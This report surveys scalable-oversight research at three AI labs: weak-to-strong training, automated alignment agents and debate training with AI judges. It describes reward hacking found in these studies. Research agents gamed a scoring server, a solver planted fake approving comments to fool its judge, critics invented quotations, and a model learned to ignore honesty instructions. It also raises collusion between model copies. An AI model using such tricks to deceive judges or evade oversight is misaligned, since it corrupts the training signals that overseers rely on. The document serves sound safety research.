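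In a larger test, the researchers used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained another assistant using Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus supplied the scores, so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy.

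*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory in which ICM, debate and bootstrapping are all ways of finding answers that are jointly likely under a pretrained model. EleutherAI had similarly suggested that weak-to-strong generalization may occur because pretraining makes the right answers easier for a student model to learn than its supervisor's particular mistakes. If these explanations are right, the methods should work best on subjects the model has already learned well.

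### Nine Claude agents working on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do weak-to-strong research. The experiment used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Qwen3 4B as the student. The main task was to choose the better of two chat replies. The researchers reserved two other tasks, checking mathematics solutions and checking programs, to test whether the agents' methods would transfer.

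Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: ordinary training on weak labels, training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about, eliciting answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that helped the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23, with the same floor and ceiling as in OpenAI's paper.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and could train models, share findings and code with the others, and send predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example received. After five more days, in which the agents worked a combined 800 hours, the best PGR was 0.97. This work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

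Agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps, because they could not run a quick, small test before a full experiment.

The comparison shows that a company can buy a lot of this kind of research cheaply. It does not show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person, because two people working eight hours a day would have worked about 112 hours in a week, and they were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

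### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

One of the agents' methods, "EM Posterior", reached a PGR of 0.78. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example and corrects the labels accordingly:

1. The student, before any fine-tuning, compares each pair of replies several times, with different wording and with the replies in both orders. Its average preference serves as a first guess, and the method also records how much the preference varies.
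2. The method estimates the supervisor's error rates. It has no correct answers, so it looks for the rates that best explain the supervisor's labels, given the student's first guesses. The rates can vary with the supervisor's confidence, the student's confidence and whether the two models agree.
3. It combines the first guess with the supervisor's label using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. This produces a new label in the form of a probability.
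4. The student trains on the new labels. Its improved predictions then help to re-estimate the error rates and update the labels, and the method repeats this process once more.

Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time on such pairs, whichever reply is better, the chance that A is better is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so the method overrules the supervisor. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, that chance falls to about 21%, and the method accepts B.

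OpenAI's confidence loss gives the student's predictions the same weight on every question at a given point in training, while EM Posterior gives them more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. But if the student's first predictions are poor, EM Posterior may misestimate the supervisor's error rates and replace correct labels with wrong ones.

### How far the agents' methods transferred

The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on held-out tasks. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. It relied heavily on the student's judgment before training, which was much weaker on code.

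The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as EM Posterior, which did not score highest. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the gain was so small because they obtained the first guesses by making the model choose A or B immediately, without reasoning, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

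The agents also found ways to game the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Even without cheating, the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers, an advantage a real supervisor would lack. The researchers acknowledge that this effectively turned their test data into data for choosing between methods. The score of 0.97 therefore shows how well a method can do when the agents searching for it get feedback based on the correct answers. The results on mathematics and coding better indicate how well the methods work elsewhere.

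### A test of automated research or a bet on the method

Anthropic's study seems to have been mainly a test of automated research. In its announcement, Anthropic says that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single, objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less tidy. Another difficult problem with a reliable score might have worked just as well for this test.

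Other passages give weak-to-strong training a more important role. The announcement calls it a proxy for scalable oversight. Anthropic also says it chose the problem because progress might help it build more general automated researchers. If the agents found a method that worked in many areas, Anthropic could use it to train them to evaluate work that has no clear score, such as an agent's plan for a research project.

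In these passages, Anthropic treats the problem as worth solving but does not commit to supervising its models this way. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gave it little reason to do so. The study also counted any method that drew out the student's ability, even one that did not rely on generalization from weak labels, so a high score is not necessarily evidence for OpenAI's original idea.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which continued the work on automation more than the work on weak supervision. They had agents reduce problems such as deception and flattery, which they chose partly because public benchmarks can measure them. They contrasted these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, including scalable oversight itself.

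In one part of the follow-up, a weaker model did help to align a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 developed training methods for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap between that version's safety scores and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was guided by benchmarks, and its best method used simple templates or public datasets, so the experiment did not test whether a strong model can learn well from a weak model's unreliable labels.

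### Weak teachers at Google

Google DeepMind has discussed weak-to-strong generalization but does not appear to have published an experiment that tests it as an oversight method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers it under the heading "Sidestepping improving human oversight". It suggests trying to get good generalization from flawed human judgments by, for example, changing the model's architecture or training objective. It also mentions combining the approach with debate and similar methods.

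Google researchers have also used weaker models to teach stronger ones, but to save computing power rather than to make the models safer. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (2024), from Google Research and Google DeepMind, used a small model's predictions as an additional signal while pretraining a larger one, and had the small model select useful training examples. This shortened training and improved the larger model. The paper's theory also addresses how low-quality supervision can help a more capable model.

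A closer parallel is the "weak-to-strong improvement" that Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, can write three solutions to a mathematics problem with about the compute that the 27-billion-parameter version needs to write one. The researchers used equal compute to collect solutions from each model, removed those with wrong final answers, and trained the larger model on each set. The smaller model's solutions improved it more than its own did, with relative gains of 5.8% and 4.3% at two levels of compute. The smaller model's solutions contained faulty reasoning more often, but they covered more problems and showed more ways of solving them.

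In that experiment, the supervision came from the answer key, which was used to select the solutions the larger model would learn from. The researchers also tried training without the answer key, either keeping every solution or using a language model to remove those it judged wrong. More than 65% of the unfiltered Gemma solutions had wrong final answers, and filtering with the language model reduced this to about 25%. In both cases, training on the larger model's own solutions worked slightly better than training on the smaller model's, so the smaller model's advantage had depended on the answer key.

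## Debate as a training method at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments with weak judges used models that were already trained, so they could not show what happens when a model trains on a judge's verdicts. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a model through debate and comparing the result with ordinary AI feedback. The model argued against itself, as in the game OpenAI proposed in 2018, and another model's judgment determined its reward, as in the AI feedback associated with Anthropic's constitutional AI.

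### One model as solver and critic

The model in training was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash and played two roles. As the solver, it wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, then judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The researchers never updated the judge, so any change in its performance came from what the solver and critic wrote.

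The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six verdicts for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both players could reason before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning. Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess.

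In OpenAI's proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. In Google DeepMind's setup, the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is right. The researchers therefore told the judge to ignore persuasive language, to remember that the critic's job was to find flaws, and to reject solutions that relied on advanced results without proving them.

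| Training | What the judge read | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The solution | Judge |
| With a critic | The solution and a critique | Judge |
| With a critic and a rebuttal | The solution, a critique and the solver's reply | Judge |
| True answers | No judge | Answer checker |

To train both roles at once, the system picked one turn of each debate at random, generated several versions of it and continued the debate from each one to a verdict. The model learned only from that turn. In debates with one solution and one critique, about half the training went into solving problems and half into criticizing solutions.

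The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

### Measuring a deceived judge

If most solutions are correct, a judge that approves nearly everything will usually be right. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a score from −1 to 1 on which 0 means that the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

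MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves and FN the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects and FP the number it approves.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of these and 6 of the wrong ones. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.74. If the solver then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might approve 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The solver's average reward rises from 0.71 to 0.92, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.29. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking.

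### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

When the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its accuracy peaked early and then declined, while its reward kept climbing. With a critic, accuracy took longer to peak but then stayed there, and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) held steady for much longer. The delay was partly due to the researchers cutting the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable.

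Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that imitated either the judge or an opponent who had found nothing wrong. About 90% of its solutions included such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding new ones. It asked how many typing orders were possible after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 had already been typed. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next, but letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after some of the remaining letters had been typed. The solver also wrote "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name in the prompts, but no critic took part. The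 judge repeated the solver's reasoning and approved the answer.

The solver did not develop these imitations when it faced a critic, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate it calculated the minimum of an expression from a value that the variables could not produce. The critic pointed this out within its 100 words, and the judge checked the point and rejected the solution. In another debate the critic objected to how a correct solution handled a special case, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

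Steady accuracy matters more than peak accuracy, as Kenton and colleagues stress. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, and so does not know when to stop training.

Irving and colleagues had worried about cycling in 2018. Kenton and colleagues looked for it by matching solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the solver at about 40%. The researchers found no clear cycling, but they compared only nearby stages, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

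### What the 45% figure measures

The paper's main result is that debate recovered 45% of a performance gap, a figure based on the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on held-out problems.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

share recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% of the gap that debate recovered is not directly comparable with OpenAI's percentages, because the floors differ. The floor here is the accuracy of a model already trained on the judge's verdicts, whereas in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments it was the accuracy of the weak supervisor itself. With the judge's own 66.7% as the floor, debate would have recovered about 76% of the gap, and training on the judge's verdicts alone about 56%. Debate's gain over that training is 2.1 percentage points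 with either floor.

The estimate is also rough because it pools only three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic, and its ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower bound of its 95% interval, the share would be about 66%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak was the higher of the two at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

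Comparing the methods at their peaks understates debate's advantage in one way. The researchers used the true answers to find the best point in each training run, which most helps a method whose accuracy later collapses. A developer who trained for a long time without picking out that point would see a larger gap between the two methods.

### Tricks that work on every problem

The model scored much better on the problems it trained on than on held-out ones when the reward was based on true answers. Unexpectedly, this gap was much smaller when the reward was based on the judge's verdicts.

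This is probably less encouraging than it sounds. A trick that persuades the judge may work on any problem, whereas a mathematical skill tends to help only with problems of a certain type. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training on a fifth of the data, the contrast grew. They suggest that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning mathematics. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model tricks that it then uses everywhere.

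They also tried simpler remedies that need no opponent. In one, the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, and the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. In another, the solver had to set out its work in short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and declined faster.

### A weaker judge and the right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge much weaker by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. It could then seldom solve a problem by itself. Training on this judge alone quickly went wrong. Adding a critic helped, and giving the solver a rebuttal helped further. With both, accuracy came close to what the ordinary judge had achieved with only a critic. In preliminary trials with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal had made no difference.

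This partly answers whether later rounds would help in training, a question Elasky and colleagues had left open. Later rounds did help here, at least for a judge that could not work out the answer.

The arguments were poor, though. With the weak judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, using capital letters for emphasis. The solver's rebuttal took the same style and accused the critic of misrepresenting it. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had both sides. The rebuttal may have supplied useful information, or it may only have cancelled the critic's advantage of speaking last, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

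### Players told to mislead

In a further test, the researchers instructed the solver to write a convincing solution with a subtle mistake and a wrong final answer. At first it did so, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, the solver gradually stopped following the instruction, and its accuracy rose to about the same peak as when it was trained without the instruction.

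This happened both with the judge alone and with a critic, because a correct solution was usually the easiest way to win approval. Debate again reached a higher peak and made the judge more reliable. When the judge was weak, training on its verdicts alone went wrong more slowly than usual, apparently because the solver spent the first fifth of training learning to ignore its instructions.

With the weak judge, the researchers also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. Training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge believed many of them, but the solver's accuracy still improved.

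The reverse happened with the critic, which the usual instructions called an "Honest Broker" whose duty was to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A prompt telling it to make the strongest case it could against the solution produced the same behaviour. In both roles, the reward outweighed the instructions, which is worrying when the instruction is to be honest, even if it is encouraging when the instruction is to deceive.

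Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned. They leave learned misbehaviour to future work.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate worked only with tight limits on the critic. In preliminary runs without these limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think a critic that exploits the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training with current models unless something restrains the players.

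The word limits solved this problem, but a critic with 100 words cannot explain a subtle error properly. The limits also make the experiment very different from the long exchanges in OpenAI's original proposal.

Choosing the limits is itself a form of supervision. The researchers had an answer key, so they could see accuracy collapse. A developer training a model to write maintainable code or plan research would not have one. That developer could still notice a critic that won nearly every debate, but would find it much harder to detect one that won slightly too often for bad reasons.

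A separate experiment suggests why the critic learned to bluff. The researchers held the solver fixed and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. It could evidently recognize the correct verdict but had difficulty persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. OpenAI's work on critiques of summaries had found a similar gap between recognizing a flaw and explaining it.

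The task also made the judge's job harder, because the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. The answer might still be right even if the critic exposes a real mistake, so the judge may have to solve the problem to be sure. In the 2018 theory, the judge would only have had to check the disputed step.

### A similar experiment in which the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a smaller experiment done the same year by a team in MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. The MATS team also trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The solver became more accurate, and with the weaker judge, debate worked better than training on the judge alone. But the judge's verdicts became much less accurate during training.

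In this experiment the judge came to reject too many correct solutions, whereas Google DeepMind's judge, working alone, approved too many wrong ones. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the version with two critiques, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because training reinforces whichever solutions score better than the model's other attempts. If the judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still receives five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The method can therefore work even with a judge that rejects nearly everything, as long as it rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones.

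| | Google DeepMind | MATS team |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the Qwen model itself |
| Problems | Private set, similar to a US olympiad qualifying exam | Harder part of MATH, a public set |
| Ability at the start | Slightly below the judge's 66.7% | Close to the maximum, before limits on reasoning |
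| Maximum critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Accuracy after training on the judge alone | Rose, then fell | Rose |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the models and the data. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and recognize most correct solutions, so it had little left to learn. They think this is why the MATS team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The model that Kenton's team trained still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticize solutions, and the team updated all of its parameters.

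The length of the critiques could matter just as much. The MATS critic had 768 tokens, several times what Google DeepMind allowed, and Google DeepMind's own critic exploited the judge when it had no limit. If so, the two experiments agree that a critic with too much space can exploit the judge. They also tested different things, since accuracy never collapsed in the MATS runs with the judge alone, so debate had no collapse to prevent. The MATS results come from one random seed, so any detailed comparison is uncertain.

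### Whether the critic needs training at all

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied which part of the debate game accounts for its results, without training any models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The group imitated a trained solver by picking the solution that scored best out of ten or twenty, and a trained critic by picking the most damaging critique, so it could strengthen each side separately. Each critique also received 20 rebuttals, which brought the total to more than 52,000 texts and about $500 per problem, so the main results cover only 28 problems.

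Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest reduced accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic removed this effect, but it made almost no difference whether the critic was an ordinary one or the most damaging of ten. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programs and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Giving the solver more thinking tokens helped less than debate on programs and visual puzzles, and more on proofs.

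A critique was most effective when it included a specific case where the program failed. One program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree. For a centre point with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. One critique also arrived at 6 but described the match as accidental, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another put the number at 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The right number is 5, because the first move reaches one neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other neighbour then takes three more on average. The second critique was right that the formula fails, but its arithmetic was wrong, and a judge that answered in a single word had no opportunity to notice the error.

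Arcadia Alignment's results seem to conflict with Google DeepMind's. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic, and they concluded that training the two together is essential. The amount of training could explain the difference. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions only weakly imitates reinforcement learning, and it cannot reveal tricks that a solver learns on one problem and uses on another. Over a long training run, a solver could learn to defeat a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may start to help only once the solver is exploiting the ordinary one, and says that its results do not settle the question.

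According to a follow-up comment on the group's post, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging critique added little except on programs with rebuttals. Some of the benefit may therefore have a less adversarial explanation, since more critiques may help mainly by making an erratic judge more consistent.

### Google DeepMind's case for debate training

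In the post that accompanied the paper, Kenton and colleagues explain why they study debate as a training method, although it could also help people check a finished model's answers. They expect current models to provide the rewards used to train the next generation, while people write the rules and audit the results. Debate is meant to keep those rewards accurate.

The researchers worry most about what mistaken rewards teach a model. A coding agent might find that it can earn a high reward by editing the tests its program has to pass. If this happens often, the model could learn more generally that the ends justify the means. The researchers think it is more important to prevent such mistakes throughout training than to use debate on special exercises in honesty. They also doubt that a cleverer judge would be enough. Every model they trained on a judge alone learned to exploit it, and they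 suspect that strong training would lead a model to find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent.

A developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, provided the solver becomes more accurate and better aligned. They admit that the actual critic, which used bold type and wrote of catastrophic flaws, fell short of this ideal.

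One weakness of the comparison is that the solver and the critic are the same model, so discarding the critic's text does not undo what the model learned by writing it. If rewarding a model for cheating on tests can affect its other behaviour, rewarding it for bluffing might too. Separate models would avoid this but would need twice the memory.

Debate also assumes that both players are trying to win. Two copies of a model already inclined to deceive its developers could instead cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues reply that they would start with a model that does not yet have this inclination, and that training rewards each copy for exposing the other. Their argument therefore applies better to preventing misalignment than to repairing it.

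The plan relies on AI judges, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate improved people's verdicts and seldom those of weaker models. It therefore warns against fully automated training in high-stakes settings. However, the study did not train the debaters, and the two results are compatible. A critic that would not improve a verdict on an ordinary answer can still be valuable in training if it stops the judge from getting worse.

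Whether this holds outside mathematics is unknown. A persuasive falsehood may be harder to expose in an essay or a research plan than in a calculation. For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues propose training a small model with a small judge and measuring the results with a more powerful model that takes no part in the training. That would show whether the small judge was being fooled, unless the powerful model was fooled in the same way.

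## Who did the work and what each lab commits to

Kenton and ten colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, wrote the 2026 debate-training paper, though one of them had left the lab by the time it came out. But university researchers, fellows and people with two employers wrote much of the work that readers associate with one of the three labs, so a count of papers per lab would be misleading.

The table below gives the publication that best represents each lab's own work on each method, followed by who did the work and at what scale.

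| | Debate | Weak-to-strong generalization | AI feedback and written standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Irving and colleagues, 2018. Staff. Images of digits and informal games between people | Burns and colleagues, 2023. Staff. GPT-4 family | *Deliberative alignment*, 2024. Staff. The released model o1 |
| Anthropic | Experiments with Claude 2, 2023. Staff, under an agenda shared with NYU. A commercial model | Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026. Staff and fellows. Qwen models of up to 4 billion parameters, with one trial on Claude Sonnet 4 | Bai and colleagues, 2022. Staff. 52 billion parameters |
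| Google DeepMind | Kenton and colleagues, 2026. Staff. Gemini 2.5 Flash class | | Lee and colleagues, 2023. Staff of Google and Google DeepMind. PaLM 2 |

One cell is empty because Google DeepMind has apparently published no test of weak-to-strong generalization as an oversight method. Five of the other cells pair a lab with a method usually associated with another lab, and this overlap needs explaining.

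The table leaves out some well-known papers with mixed authorship. One is a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. Most of them worked outside Anthropic, and the study's strongest debaters were copies of an OpenAI model, but Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes the study as coming "from the AI startup Anthropic".

Anthropic's weak-to-strong study is a borderline case. Anthropic announced it as an "Anthropic Fellows study", after its programme to speed up safety research and develop new researchers. But according to the technical post by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, only part of the research took place within that programme.

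### Researchers who changed employers

The three people who proposed debate in 2018 all left OpenAI, but only Geoffrey Irving clearly took the method to one of the other two labs. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and by 2023 was at Google DeepMind, where he co-wrote the paper on doubly-efficient debate. He then became chief scientist of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, where he worked with Google DeepMind researchers on prover-estimator debate.

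Paul Christiano's influence is harder to trace. He had been looking for ways to break a hard question into easier ones that a model could answer honestly, and Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate "became a variant of that scheme". Christiano was still working on debate at OpenAI in 2020, and by 2024 he was head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He is not an author of the main debate experiments at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

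The direct evidence suggests that Samuel Bowman and Tamera Lanham brought debate to Anthropic. In its account of its 2023 experiments with Claude 2, Anthropic traces the agenda to them. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, may have encouraged the work, but he is not among the 28 people Anthropic thanks for their help and feedback.

That list of thanks includes Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, and Irving, then at Google DeepMind. Researchers working on debate at the three competing companies were evidently discussing one another's work, so ideas could pass between labs without anyone changing jobs.

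At least three of the twelve people who wrote OpenAI's 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization later worked on related problems at Anthropic. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, and Leike contributed to Anthropic's 2025 paper on training without labels. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner helped write Anthropic's 2026 weak-to-strong study. Kirchner had also led OpenAI's work on prover-verifier games.

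Leike has worked at all three companies. He spent four years at DeepMind and moved to OpenAI in early 2021, according to the introduction to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). At DeepMind he worked on RLHF and on recursive reward modelling, in which people train models on simpler tasks and then use those models to help with harder ones. He had moved to Anthropic by his 2024 talk on scaling RLHF.

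Bowman led the NYU group while also working at Anthropic, so he had a say in both groups' research and NYU was not a typical outside partner. The published papers do not show which institution's priorities came first.

### Anthropic's portfolio of scenarios

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic describes a "portfolio approach" to safety research, intended to prepare for several futures "rather than betting on a single possible scenario". The company is most uncertain about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe.

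If the problem is easy, Anthropic thinks RLHF and constitutional AI may already be largely sufficient. If it is somewhat harder, improving techniques such as constitutional AI could still achieve a lot. In a harder case, the most promising approach may be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. If the problem is close to impossible, Anthropic's role would be to produce the evidence needed to persuade people to stop.

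Anthropic lists debate among the oversight methods it is studying, along with extensions of constitutional AI, AI-assisted human supervision, adversarial testing and evaluations written by models. It does not rank these methods, and debate has no scenario of its own in this scheme. Weak-to-strong generalization is absent because OpenAI had not yet introduced the term, although Anthropic was already studying how models generalize.

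The portfolio is therefore spread mainly across kinds of safety research, of which oversight is one. Anthropic promises that "our approach and resource allocation will rapidly adjust" as it learns which scenario it is in. But the document is more than three years old and gives no budget or staffing for any method, so readers cannot use it to check whether effort has shifted.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from January 2025, collects problems that members of its Alignment Science team considered important. Anthropic warns that this is not a list of what the team is working on, and says it lacks the capacity to invest in many of these directions itself.

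Methods identified with the other two labs feature prominently. The oversight section of *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* covers debate, prover-verifier games and weak-to-strong generalization, but not constitutional AI. It also suggests a way to test different methods under the same conditions:

1. Start with a reliable reward and deliberately add systematic errors to it.
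2. Make sure the model understands those errors, for instance by describing them in its instructions.
3. Train the model on the faulty reward, with help from an oversight technique such as debate.
4. Measure the results with the original, reliable reward.

A developer could run this test with debate, then repeat it using only the examples on which the faulty reward is most likely to be right. The model would be able to cheat from the start, so the researchers would not have to wait for it to find a flaw. Anthropic recommends the test to others, which shows that it wants the answer but not that it has assigned anyone to find it.

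Anthropic's publications suggest that debate has become a low priority. The index of its *Alignment Science Blog* has nearly eighty entries from April 2022 to July 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions debate. Several entries cover constitutions, one covers weak-to-strong research, and many more cover auditing models, monitoring them and testing for sabotage. But the index is incomplete and omits the 2023 debate experiments with Claude 2, so it doesn't prove that such work has stopped.

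### Google DeepMind's preference for debate

Google DeepMind's researchers are much more willing to rank oversight methods. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they rank debate first, partly because its "compelling theoretical properties" let them study some of its behaviour before superhuman systems exist.

Google DeepMind's researchers give AI feedback a different role, as an approximation of careful oversight. Overseeing a difficult answer carefully takes a lot of work, so a developer needs a less demanding method that can cover many more cases. The researchers cite constitutional AI as an example of prompting a model to provide one. For the million-line program, a debate might produce a careful verdict on a few important sections, while an AI judge does a less demanding check of the rest and requests further guidance where its confidence is low.

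Under this plan, debate and AI feedback are parts of the same system, so a lab would need both even if it were certain that debate was the best method. Kenton and colleagues' experiment combines them even more closely, because an AI judge decides each debate. A lab that works on two methods is therefore not always doing so in case one fails.

The Amplified Oversight team's work fits this ranking. In the post accompanying its debate-training results, the team said it would continue the work, particularly on tasks that have no checkable answer and on critics that exploit the judge in later turns.

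The team also has smaller projects. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that the field has mostly looked for machine-learning solutions, and examines how people check facts with AI help. Showing raters evidence that an AI had found helped them a lot, but also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. Another project, MONA, removes a model's incentive to plan multi-step reward hacks, even those the overseer could not detect.

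Google DeepMind's closest counterpart to Anthropic's recent constitutional work comes from a different team, Deep Alignment, which has explored training Gemini models on synthetic documents to instil positive principles. According to Shah and Farquhar, this team is fairly new and tries to get its projects into production. The safety group had previously avoided working on current priorities for Gemini because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now thinks progress on today's models may carry over to the systems that will speed up AI research.

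### OpenAI's general principles

OpenAI was more specific about its methods in 2022 than in its recent statements of principle. That year, *Our approach to alignment research* proposed training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and training them to do alignment research. Its aim was "a scalable training signal" for very capable systems. Critic models and debate would both fit the proposal to help people evaluate other systems.

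Leike gave a more direct answer in the discussion of *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, where a reader asked whether researchers were giving up on debate and on iterated amplification, a related method that combines answers to easier subquestions. He said OpenAI planned to continue with both. He expected scalable oversight to do "a lot of the heavy lifting" in aligning models that could do alignment research about as well as people. His reply is good evidence of OpenAI's intentions at the time, but he has since left the company.

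The newer statements describe goals that many methods could serve. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company looks for safety methods "that become more effective as models become more capable". Debate, critics and weak-to-strong training are all supposed to have this property. *Hello World*, which introduced OpenAI's alignment research blog, gives the aim of safely developing AI that can improve itself. It describes the blog as a "lab notebook" for early ideas, so a post there is not necessarily a company commitment.

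OpenAI also lists "defense in depth" among its principles, meaning that it stacks several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The principle is about using safeguards, so it gives little indication of how OpenAI divides its research effort between oversight methods. A company could study five methods and deploy only the best, or study one thoroughly and add ordinary monitoring.

### Use in released models

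Training models on written standards has the strongest record in production. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train o1, and Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on its released models since Claude Opus 4.5.

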